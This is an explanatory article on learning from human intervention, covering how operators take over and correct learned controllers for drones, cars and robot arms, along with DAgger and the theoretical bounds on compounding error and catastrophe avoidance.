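# Learning from human intervention: how an operator takes over a learned controller and corrects it

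## How an operator takes over a learned controller and corrects it

Learning from human intervention is a method of training a controller, the software that steers a machine, while the machine is in use. A human operator watches the learned controller drive a car, fly a drone or move a robot arm, and takes over when it seems about to fail. During this intervention, the machine follows the operator's actions instead of the controller's. The system records what the operator did in each situation, and a training procedure then changes the controller to act as the operator did.

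Learning from human intervention is a branch of imitation learning, in which a controller learns by copying human behaviour. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, the controller learns only from good human runs, so it has no example of how to recover from a bad position, and some bad positions end in irreparable damage. Learning from intervention addresses this weakness.

### A drone that learns to land

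In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) taught a simulated four-rotor drone to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. The task is simple enough to introduce the field's basic terms.

The controller, which most papers call a policy, is the learned function that maps the drone's observations to its actions. Here it is a small neural network. A state is the whole situation at one instant, including things no sensor detects, such as the wind. The controller receives only an observation of the state, which consists of fifteen numbers describing the drone's position, orientation and motion, and the landing pad's position and apparent size in the image from a downward-facing camera. An action is one setting of the four joystick commands (roll, pitch, yaw and throttle), and the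 controller issues a new one 10.5 times a second. Each attempt, or episode, starts from a random horizontal position at a fixed height and ends at touchdown or after 500 steps (about 48 seconds). The drone succeeds if it lands within half a metre of the pad's centre.

A demonstration is a whole episode that a human flies. The system stores every observation alongside the action the human chose. Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to use such records: a standard supervised-learning routine adjusts the controller's parameters θ until its actions lie close to the human's. Write π_θ(s_t) for the controller's action in state s_t and a_t for the human's action there. The routine minimises

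Σ_t ‖π_θ(s_t) − a_t‖²

which is the sum of squared differences over all recorded time steps.

That sum covers only states the human visited, and a good pilot visits few bad ones. If the cloned controller drifts sideways on the way down, the drone arrives low and off-centre, in an unseen state, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had this problem with a real drone that had to fly between trees. Their pilots steered around trees early, so the recordings were mostly of straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller's small errors brought the drone head-on towards a tree, closer than any pilot had been. It then needed a hard turn, but the recordings contained none for it to copy.

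Many unseen states lead only to a failed attempt. A drone that lands 70 centimetres from the centre has failed the task but may be undamaged. A state is catastrophic if nobody can undo its harm and the operator would never accept it, even during training. This definition goes back to *Trial without Error*, in which Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied human intervention in Atari games. They deliberately give no formula and let the human decide which states are catastrophic. In their example, a car may drive slowly while it learns but must not hit a pedestrian, even at the start of training.

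The landing task is simulated, so a failure can't cause real damage. The experiment still shows how the procedure runs, and Goecks and colleagues expected it to work in much the same way on physical drones.

### The takeover loop

Goecks and colleagues set out their procedure as an algorithm with two processes that run at the same time. The main process flies the drone:

1. The program reads an observation.
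2. The controller proposes an action.
3. If the operator is holding the joystick trigger, the drone carries out the operator's action, and the program adds the observation and that action to a dataset of human behaviour.
4. If the operator is not holding the trigger, the drone carries out the controller's action, and the program adds nothing to the dataset.
5. At the end of each episode the program measures performance. The loop continues until performance reaches a chosen threshold.

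The second process trains the controller on a separate processor thread. It keeps checking whether the dataset has grown. When it finds new entries, it draws batches of 64 stored pairs, compares the controller's actions with the human's, and adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce the squared difference. It stops once the error reaches 0.005 or after 2,000 rounds, then goes back to checking. Releasing the trigger returns the drone to the controller, which may have changed since the operator took over.

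An operator gives a demonstration by holding the same trigger from the start of an episode to touchdown, whereas a takeover may last only three seconds. In their combined method, Goecks and colleagues had each participant give demonstrations in the first half of the episodes and make takeovers in the second. Demonstrations came first because a controller with random starting parameters behaves too erratically to learn quickly from takeovers alone.

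The operator in this loop sees only the camera picture, not the proposal in step 2, so the controller's error has begun to take effect before the correction starts. In the setup used by Saunders and colleagues, the overseer saw each proposed action before the game received it and could replace a bad one with a safe one. They had to slow the game down to make that possible.

Step 4 is also a design choice, and researchers disagree about it. Under the rule above, stretches that the controller flies well are left out of the data. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses a two-armed robot to fold towels and pack chains into boxes, keeps the controller's own actions as well. It labels each stretch by whether the human or the controller produced it, and discards every episode that did not end in success. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried training on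 the unassisted stretches of its real robot arm's runs, but the controller got worse, probably because those stretches were of poor quality. It went back to using only takeovers and demonstrations.

### Preventing harm now and preventing the error later

The takeover prevents immediate harm by replacing the controller's action with the operator's. Updating the controller is meant to prevent the same error later, and either step can work without the other.

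A safety driver in a car whose software never changes performs only the first function. So does the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues built, a classifier that learns from the human's past decisions which actions to stop and then takes over the human's job. The Blocker stays in place permanently, so it keeps stopping catastrophic actions even if the learner forgets what it learned and tries them again. Conversely, a controller can learn from corrections that the machine never carried out, as in DAgger, which the next part describes.

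One experiment used different people to correct the controller and to keep the car safe. *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, trained a controller to weave a real car between simulated parked cars. One driver produced the training data by taking over from the controller with an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals, while a second person sat as safety driver throughout.

A takeover can rescue the drone without correcting the controller, and the visible recovery is easy to mistake for a correction. The system stores the operator's actions, but the landing algorithm doesn't check that the updated controller now acts properly in the state that prompted the takeover. The update lowers the average error over the whole dataset, so that particular error can persist even when the average is low. At 10.5 actions a second, three seconds of correction produce about 31 stored pairs. By the end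 of the longest training runs in the drone experiment, the dataset held about 1,575 pairs on average, so that takeover would make up 2 per cent of it, or roughly one pair in each batch of 64. Some later designs therefore give corrections extra weight. Smith and colleagues, for instance, draw half of all their training samples from takeovers.

### Offline retraining and DAgger

Offline retraining is the usual alternative. Engineers gather a fixed set of recorded data, train a new version of the controller outside live operation, and release it. Behaviour cloning on a batch of demonstrations is the simplest case.

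Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It is an older attempt to get data from the controller's own mistakes. An expert first performs the task, and the algorithm trains a controller on the recorded data. The controller then runs, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains the next controller on all of it, and repeats. At the end, it returns the controller that did best on validation data. In the simplest form, the expert's labels don't affect the run in progress. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the controller's at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round.

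The table compares the three methods in their plain forms.

| | Takeover loop | Offline retraining on demonstrations | Original DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts at the moment of danger? | The operator | After release, the controller, unless there is a separate safeguard | The controller, or a weighted coin toss between controller and expert |
| Which states enter the data? | Those in which the operator held control | Those in a fixed record of human runs | Every state visited during the run |
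| Does the human feel the effect of each correction? | Yes | Yes, while demonstrating | No, if the expert only supplies labels |
| How soon does the controller change? | Within the session, possibly within the flight | After a full cycle of collection, training and release | After each round of labelling |
| Does anyone test the new version before use? | No | Yes, if the engineers choose to | The final version, yes; earlier versions must run to gather data |

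In its basic form, DAgger gives the human no way to stop a partly trained controller from crashing. Ross and colleagues let the pilot in the forest flights take over or force an emergency landing, because the algorithm would otherwise have had to collect data on crashes. They noted that this limited the data to states inside a safe region, and that DAgger's theoretical guarantees then held only if some learnable controller could stay inside that region. Goecks and colleagues' main criticism of the forest flights is that the human "is never in direct control", which is fair to the algorithm but not quite to the flights.

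Labelling everything the controller does can waste effort on situations that a competent controller never meets. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must push one object clear of a cluster. A good run needs a few simple pushes, but a bad run ends in a tangle that calls for complicated manoeuvres, which DAgger requires the expert to label and the controller to learn. Takeovers are more selective, which Goecks and colleagues count as an advantage because the controller learns only from the states that matter. However, a poor approach that the operator fails to notice goes unrecorded.

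Offline retraining can also use takeovers, not just demonstrations. Engineers can freeze the controller, record an operator's takeovers for a day, and train on them that evening. Gu and colleagues compared this method with their own system, which updates during the session, and the two performed comparably by the end. The states in the data depend on who was in control during recording, and engineers can decide separately when to train.

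People steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing what the car does, and adjusting. The forest pilots had no such feedback while they labelled, because the controller was still flying the drone, and they tended to turn the stick too far. A controller that learns to copy these exaggerated turns can quickly get worse. To help the pilots, Ross and colleagues drew a line on the screen showing roughly where each command would have sent the drone, and replayed the video at a third of its real speed.

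Laskey and colleagues measured the difficulty in a pilot study. Ten people trained a physical robot on the pushing task, both by steering it and by labelling its runs afterwards. After 60 runs, the controllers trained by steering succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those trained by labelling 40 per cent. The participants' labels were often inconsistent, which fits the explanation that people label poorly without feedback, but the labelled runs also contained harder states, which may account for part of the gap. The study compared labelling with full demonstrations and involved no takeovers. The case for takeovers therefore also depends on Kelly and colleagues' argument that a person with uninterrupted control during a correction is in the same position as a demonstrator and should give actions of the same quality. They are also wary of the coin-toss version of DAgger, because a driver whose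 commands take effect only some of the time experiences something like steering lag and may overcorrect.

**How soon the controller changes.** Goecks and colleagues want a short delay between a correction and the controller's update because in control engineering, a long lag between an input and its effect can make a system unstable. An operator who sees no result from a correction has to keep correcting the same fault. But learning from takeovers does not require any particular speed. Kelly and colleagues retrained only between rounds, most of which added 2,000 human actions. Gu and colleagues fall between the two, producing a new version after every five successful episodes and the final version less than an hour after the session started.

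Offline retraining has a clear advantage in testing. Engineers can try a new version in a simulator and on a test track, and compare it with its predecessor, before it controls anything. In the landing algorithm, new parameters take effect as soon as the second process has computed them, and an update that corrects the controller's behaviour in one state can worsen it in another. The only protection is the operator, who may be used to how an earlier version behaved. Gu and colleagues limit the problem by changing versions only between episodes, so that each episode uses the same controller throughout. However, the number of successful episodes triggers the change, and a new version does not have to pass a test first.

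For aircraft this is a serious objection. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists model updates among the changes to which AI systems may be sensitive, and wants assurance to cover a system's whole life. Its guidance for companies seeking approval, Soudain's *EASA Concept Paper*, includes a framework for showing that training and verification data are correct and representative. It is hard to see how a controller that changes in flight, on data that did not exist at take-off, could meet such a requirement. Recording takeovers in flight and retraining on the ground would fit it much more easily.

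### Catastrophes that the last action can still prevent

A takeover helps only if the operator can still do something useful. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if adjusting course just beforehand still prevents it. In the video game Pong, they made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. Entering it is locally avoidable because the paddle can always move up. Losing a point often isn't, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

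The landing drone can meet both kinds. If it drifts away from the pad at a good height, a push on the stick brings it back. If it is dropping too fast near the ground, full throttle may come too late. Suppose it descends at 2 metres a second and can slow down by 2 metres a second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. Suppose also that the operator takes 0.8 seconds to see the problem and respond, which is the average time the human in the Pong experiment spent on each observation. In that time the drone falls another 1.6 metres and the controller issues eight more actions. The operator can therefore prevent the crash only if the danger becomes visible above 2.6 metres. Between 1 and 2.6 metres, immediate full throttle would still prevent the crash, but the operator can't respond in time, and below 1 metre even immediate full throttle is too late.

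So the mechanism depends on both the machine's physics and the operator's speed. Saunders and colleagues therefore rule out inherently fast tasks, and Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit domains where a human cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

Local avoidability also determines how much the operator has to know. In the Atari experiments, which used only locally avoidable catastrophes, the overseer had to recognise imminent danger and choose one action to avert it, but did not need to play the game well. An operator who must prevent catastrophes that are not locally avoidable has to recognise a mistake long before the danger is visible. Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both kinds, and expect human intervention to be more useful against the locally avoidable ones.

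### Who decides when control changes hands

In the landing task the operator decides when to take over and when to let go. Researchers call this human-gated control. Kelly and colleagues, whose algorithm takes its name from the idea, write it as a switch:

π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

Here x is the full state, o is the controller's observation of it, π_H is the human's action and π_N is the controller's. The gate g equals 1 when the human judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The human's action and the gate depend on x, while the controller's action depends only on o, because a person in the car usually perceives more than the controller's inputs contain. In their car, the driver set the gate to 1 by turning the steering wheel and back to 0 by pressing a button.

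The drawback is that somebody has to watch all the time, as Goecks and colleagues acknowledge of their own system. In robot-gated control, an automatic monitor determines when to call the human. *Reward-DAgger* (2026), for example, uses a model that estimates task progress from camera images, and calls the human on signs of failure such as a sudden loss of progress. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives a formal definition in which the monitor must rely on the state and the controller's action alone, because nobody has yet asked the human what they would do. A human deciding whether to step in can also compare the controller's action with their own. In robot-gated control, a second rule can make that comparison only after the human has stepped in, and it then determines whether to keep requesting help.

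Both kinds of gate give the human either full control or none. Smith and colleagues propose a blend instead. The operator still decides when to step in, but the robot then carries out a weighted average of the operator's and the controller's actions. The controller's share, α, falls when its action disagrees with the operator's, when the state is far from its training data, or when the operator pushes hard. With two of the authors as operators, blending raised the controller's later success rate without help on two real tasks by 30 percentage points or more over full takeovers. The gains were smaller with novices. How fast the controller's influence disappears matters in an emergency. Under their formula, a full push on the stick brings the target for α almost to zero in the directions of the push, and the actual value moves halfway to the target at each time step. A controller that had full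 control therefore keeps about half its influence after one step and about an eighth after three.

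## Theory: why corrections on the controller's own states reduce error

Behaviour cloning teaches a controller what to do in the states a human reached, but after release the controller has to act in the states it reaches itself. Theorists have worked out how much this mismatch can increase the controller's loss over a whole run, and how much of that increase a human can remove by correcting the controller in those states. Most of their results are bounds, which don't predict how well a particular controller will perform. An upper bound guarantees that the loss stays below some figure in every problem of a given kind, and a lower bound shows that no method can always do better than some figure.

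In the basic setting, a run lasts H steps and the human always chooses the right action. Each step receives a penalty between 0 (on course) and 1 (completely off course). The controller's error rate, ε, is the chance that its action at a given step differs from the human's. Its loss is its expected total penalty over a run, minus the human's.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the run length, as εH². This growth is called compounding error, and it happens because a longer run gives the controller more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect.

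Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the controller must get the previous t − 1 steps right. If it is completely lost from then on, it pays for that step and all later ones, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

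loss = Σ_t ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1), for t from 1 to H

which is never more than εH² and, when mistakes are rare, comes to about half of it.

For a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, the sum shows that a controller that never recovers spends about 4.9 steps off course on average. Roughly nine runs in ten contain no mistake, and the others spend about 51 steps off course each. At the same error rate, a run of 1,000 steps averages 368 steps off course, which is 75 times as many for a run ten times as long.

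### The DAgger bound

DAgger has an expert label the states that the controller itself visits. In their analysis, Ross and colleagues replace one factor of H with u, the most a single wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the human takes over immediately afterward. If the human can always get back on course within two steps, u is about 2.

The proof imagines that the controller acts for the first part of a run and the human for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action, in a state that the controller has reached by itself. If the controller chooses as the human would, the cost stays the same. If not, it rises by at most u. It takes H such moves to get from a run that the human steers throughout to one that the controller steers throughout, so

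loss ≤ uεH

In the example, this is 2 × 0.001 × 100, or 0.2 steps off course instead of 4.9.

In the cloning bound, ε is the error rate in states the human visits, but here it is the error rate in states the controller visits. Cloning can make the first rate small and leave the second large, as in the forest flights.

DAgger's labels are meant to reduce the error rate in the controller's own states. Over many rounds, the average error approaches that of the best single controller in hindsight, so at least one of the controllers must do about that well on the states it visits. Ross and colleagues show that roughly uH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a loss of uεH plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of that best controller. The 100-step task would need about 200 rounds, and the constant could easily be much larger than the 0.2 steps unless training went on for longer.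 The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't generally have.

How much corrections reduce error depends on u. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows this with three small decision problems, each with only one cost-free state. In the first, a single correct action leads back to that state, but cloning's loss can still be on the order of εH² because it may never have learned that action. In the second, the way back takes k steps, and DAgger's loss is on the order of kεH. In the third, there is no way back, and every algorithm, including DAgger, can have a loss on the order of εH².

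### When leaving the course is fatal

Now suppose that leaving the course destroys the vehicle. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. The controller that recovers in two steps is then as likely to destroy the vehicle as the one that never recovers, because the first mistake leaves it no chance to recover.

If the vehicle instead crashes only after a mistake goes uncorrected for three steps, the controller that never recovers still crashes in 9.3 per cent of runs, while the one that recovers in two steps doesn't crash. Learned recovery therefore helps only if a recoverable state comes before the fatal one. Otherwise, the controller has to make fewer mistakes, or somebody has to stop the action before it takes effect. This is the starting point for separate guarantees about irreversible mistakes.

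Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, make a related criticism of DAgger. Its advantage holds only if any wrong action does little damage, and they note that this is often untrue in high-risk settings. People most want a human operator in those settings.

### A bound for takeovers

The DAgger bound doesn't automatically apply to takeovers, which, as *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) notes, label only some of the states. Liu and colleagues prove a bound for this kind of data. At each step, they compare two futures. In one the expert acts now, in the other the controller does, and in both the expert acts from then on. If the controller's action would lose more than a threshold p, the expert takes over. After training on the recorded takeovers,

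loss ≤ pH + δε_bH²

Here δ is the share of steps at which the expert takes over, and ε_b is the trained controller's error rate on the recorded states. The term pH accounts for small mistakes that the expert lets pass, and δε_bH² accounts for corrections the controller has failed to learn. With a higher threshold, the expert takes over less often, so δ falls and pH rises.

Suppose the expert tolerates a loss of up to 0.01 steps per action and takes over 5 per cent of the time, and that ε_b is 0.001. Over 100 steps the bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 10 for cloning at the same error rate.

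The bound reduces to the cloning bound when the expert holds control throughout, because p is then 0, δ is 1, and every recorded run is a demonstration. It does not reduce to the cloning bound when the expert never steps in. In that case δ is 0 and p must be as large as the worst single mistake, which leaves only loss ≤ pH. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, p is close to H and the bound is vacuous.

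With a well-chosen threshold, Liu and colleagues can reduce the loss to about ε_bH, ignoring logarithmic factors, without assuming that every mistake is easy to repair. They instead assume that the losses from single actions have a mean of about ε_b and a distribution whose tail shrinks exponentially on the same scale, so large losses are extremely rare. They report that the tasks they tested meet this condition. A controller that almost always acts well but destroys the vehicle once in a thousand steps would not meet it, so the condition partly reintroduces the assumption about recovery.

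The bound also assumes that takeovers happen exactly when the loss exceeds the threshold. Liu and colleagues use an automatic criterion for this because they consider human decisions about when to step in too random to rely on. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training self-driving cars, instead allows for human error in its theory. It assumes a small chance that the human fails to take over when the controller chooses an unsafe action, and another that the human acts unsafely after taking over. It uses these two probabilities to derive a limit on failures during training.

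In the fatal version of the example, an operator who stops nine in ten of the controller's mistakes before they take effect, and always acts safely afterwards, reduces the chance of disaster from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

### Whether corrections beat more demonstrations

A cleverer way of learning from demonstrations might do as well as DAgger, so DAgger's smaller upper bound does not prove that cloning is worse. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, cloning can learn the task perfectly from one demonstration. The example shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not how much data a learner needs to reduce that rate.

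Rajaraman and colleagues therefore study how the loss depends on the amount of data. With |S| possible states and N runs, they prove that every algorithm has a loss on the order of |S|H²/N in some problem, even if it can query the expert at every state it visits. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Active querying therefore doesn't improve the worst-case rate for such experts.

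Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain why error can grow with the square of the run length H. At each step, the chance that the learner reaches a state where it has never seen the expert act is about |S|/N. It then has to guess, and since it doesn't know where its actions lead, it can't plan a way back. The chance that this has happened by step t is about |S|t/N, and adding this up over the run gives the H² growth. If the learner knows the system's dynamics, it can plan a return, and the best achievable growth drops to H^(3/2).

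The lower bound doesn't contradict the DAgger bound. In the hard problems, a mistake is difficult to repair, so u is of order H and uεH is no better than εH². The lower bound shows that corrections give no advantage in some problems, but they may still give one where mistakes are easy to repair.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attack the case for corrections from the other side. They argue that cloning compounds error much less often than people think. Their version of cloning maximises the probability that the controller assigns to the human's recorded actions. With a deterministic human, its loss is at most on the order of

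R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can bring, and |Π| is the number of controllers that the learner can choose from. H doesn't appear. If every step carries a reward, R grows with H and so does the loss, but only linearly.

In their proof, Foster and colleagues analyse whole runs instead of single steps. The controller and the human produce the same run until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever one is steering. Demonstrations can therefore be used to reduce it directly. In the earlier example, the error rate per step stayed at 0.001 as the run grew from 100 to 1,000 steps, so the share of runs with a mistake rose from 9.5 to 63 per cent. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and their guarantee on the share of runs with a mistake doesn't get worse as runs get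 longer.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference from Rajaraman and colleagues. One is parameter sharing, where the same learned function acts at every step, so what the controller learns at step 10 also helps at step 60. Rajaraman and colleagues allow an unrelated rule for each step, and Foster and colleagues agree that in that case cloning can lose on the order of H² and corrections can help. Nearly all practical controllers share parameters, so this point favours Foster and colleagues.

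The other assumption, that some setting of the controller's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, is harder to accept when the expert is a human operator. Foster and colleagues met it in their experiments by using a trained network as the expert and giving the learner the same architecture. Loss then hardly changed with the length of the run in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but it rose in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. A human driver can see things that are missing from the controller's inputs, so an exact copy may not exist. Foster and colleagues leave a full study of that case to later work.

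They also describe a two-step task in which corrections help a great deal. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a bad first action is easy to repair. A controller trained offline has to learn the pattern, while one trained with corrections can learn just the repair, which takes only a handful of runs. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles landing a drone, where copying a perfect approach may be harder than learning to push the stick back when the pad slides out of view.

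The results so far assume that the human never makes a mistake. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an expert who errs with probability η at each of H steps. Cloning then needs about (1 − η)^(−H) times as many demonstrations. If the expert errs in 5 per cent of steps, fewer than one in a hundred 100-step demonstrations is free of mistakes, and the factor is about 170. If the learner can instead query the same expert in the states the learner itself visits, and knows how the mistakes are distributed, the number of runs needed grows only as H². The paper's experiments used language models doing arithmetic and school mathematics, not machines with operators.

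The analysis assumes the same slip rate for demonstrations and corrections, which may understate how often people slip during takeovers. *Q-OIL* (2026) scored human actions on a scale where the best action gets 1.00 and higher numbers are worse. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers 3.16, and in 30.1 per cent of takeovers the robot made negative progress towards its goal. Some of this is expected because takeovers often start in awkward positions, but people may still correct worst in the states where corrections are most useful.

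The comparison also depends on the unit of human effort. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, including runs in which the expert labels every step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled states. Their algorithm runs the controller, picks one state at random, gets the right action for that state from the expert and updates the controller immediately. With N labels, its loss is at most on the order of uH·log|Π|/N. If a label takes C times as much effort as one step of a demonstration, this guarantee is better than cloning's when C is well below R/u. In the 100-step example, with one point of reward for each step on course and u = 2, C must be well below 50.

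Li and Zhang tested their algorithm on four simulated control tasks, each 1,000 steps long, with a pretrained network supplying the labels. It matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, but gained little on the easier ones. A real takeover records a string of neighbouring states, which vary less than states picked from separate runs, so the bound doesn't cover it directly. However, Li and Zhang note that a short correction may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately.

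### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof requires the controller to match the human exactly. That is possible when the choice is between two buttons, but a controller that sets a steering angle will always be off by some fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can bring its average distance from the human's actions close to zero and still never match them exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, ε is then 1, and neither the cloning bound nor Foster and colleagues' result usefully limits the controller's error.

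If error is measured by how close the controller's actions are to the human's, rather than by whether they match exactly, it can compound much faster than quadratically. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the loss exceeds the error on the human's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth controller that reacts to the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of random noise.

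A simplified version of their argument shows how this can happen. Let x be the distance from the centre line and u_t the steering command, with

x_(t+1) = ±1.05·x_t + u_t

where the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. If the human always stays at x = 0, the demonstrations never reveal it. A controller that steers in proportion to x can cancel the drift for one sign, but then it more than doubles the error at every step for the other. The safest choice is not to steer at all, and even then the error grows by 5 per cent a step, so that one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps. (This small system is unstable. The full proof uses two dimensions, where each system is stable until the controller interferes.) One correction by a human who starts away from the centre line would reveal the sign.

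When Simchowitz and colleagues trained controllers on their test problem, error on held-out human data fell during training while performance in operation got worse, so checking only the fit to human data would have missed the failure. Random commands did better than any of the learned controllers. The result proves that exponential compounding of error can happen, but not that it is common. Simchowitz and colleagues designed the problem to be hard, and Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth.

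Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matching possible again but adds its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that even in stable systems, no offline method can in general achieve an error below order H times the sum of the rounding error and the error from limited data.

Some methods reduce compounding error without asking the human for corrections. Action chunking, in which the controller commits to several actions at a time instead of reacting at every step, avoided exponential error growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a controller that uses only the current state can grow as 2^H over H steps, while chunks of k actions limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten,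 this limit is still a factor of 26 billion, so the bound is unlikely to fully explain why chunking works in practice. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that, for some unstable systems, no method can avoid exponential growth from demonstrations alone.

Better demonstrations are another option. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the human's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gets this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, and concludes that in theory there is no need to query the expert repeatedly. This is a serious alternative to takeovers for a robot arm in an empty workspace. On a public road, it would mean deliberately disturbing the steering while the driver tries to keep the car safe. Fixed-size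 noise also provides data only near the human's path, and a controller that has misread a junction may be far from it.

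## Theory: when limited human help can prevent irreversible mistakes

The bounds on compounding error weaken when a single mistake can destroy the vehicle. Some theorists study this case, asking how rarely a learner (the controller together with its training algorithm) can consult a human and still almost never cause a catastrophe.

### Why the usual guarantees don't apply

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a better policy. They count an algorithm as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Most such algorithms try every action and keep the ones that work.

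*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which learning by trial and error fails. One action earns a reward of 1 in every round. The other leads to a trap, a state in which the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Standard guarantees assume that there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each episode. Other guarantees compare the learner only with what was still possible after its earlier errors, so a driving controller can satisfy them even after it has crashed the car.

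*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows that a controller sometimes cannot gather enough evidence safely before it takes a risk. In one example, the controlled device may be healthy or worn. Stronger commands earn more reward, but on a worn device they use up a limited heat margin. Only these commands reveal whether the device is worn, and the information they give is proportional to the margin they would use. There is therefore a fixed limit on the evidence the controller can gather before it exceeds a worn device's margin, however long it waits. The evidence it needs grows with the length of the run, T. If the permitted chance of a violation is 1/T², it needs about 2 ln T, which is 13.8 units for 1,000 rounds and 27.6 for a million. The result depends on the task. In a braking problem, where the hardest braking is both safe and informative, Saligrama's controller learns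 without help.

A learner can also do nothing when in doubt. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always earns zero reward. The paper's cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution, but no algorithm can do so if every situation is far from familiar ones. Abstaining must also be safe. A robot arm over an empty table can usually stop safely, but a drone flying among trees may not be able to.

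### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor, a human or trusted program that it can consult. In each round t the learner observes a situation x_t. It then either chooses an action or queries the mentor, in which case the mentor's action takes effect and the learner sees what it was. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The objective is the product

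μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T

which is the chance of getting through all T rounds.

If the payoff is 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the average is 0.999 but the product is 0.37. The product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, so a catastrophe is more likely than not. To survive 1,000 rounds with 99 per cent probability, the learner must keep the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per round.

Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a standard. Suppose an algorithm runs for T rounds and has a 1/√T risk of an irreversible mistake in each. Its average loss tends to zero as T grows, which normally counts as success. But over 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1 per cent per round, and the chance of avoiding such a mistake in every round is about e^(−100).

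Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the learner's, computed on the same situations, and require total regret to approach zero as T grows. Risk can't shrink as a run goes on, so this requirement compares learners set up for runs of different lengths. A learner set up for a longer run must be more careful from the start. The researchers also want the share of rounds with a query to approach zero, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

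The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so a learner that matches a reckless mentor has no regret and may still crash. The learner learns only from queries to the mentor and never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

### Similar situations

A query about one situation is useful elsewhere only if the answer carries over. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalisation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. For any other situation x′, they require

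|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

so borrowing the mentor's answer from x′ changes the chance of survival by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

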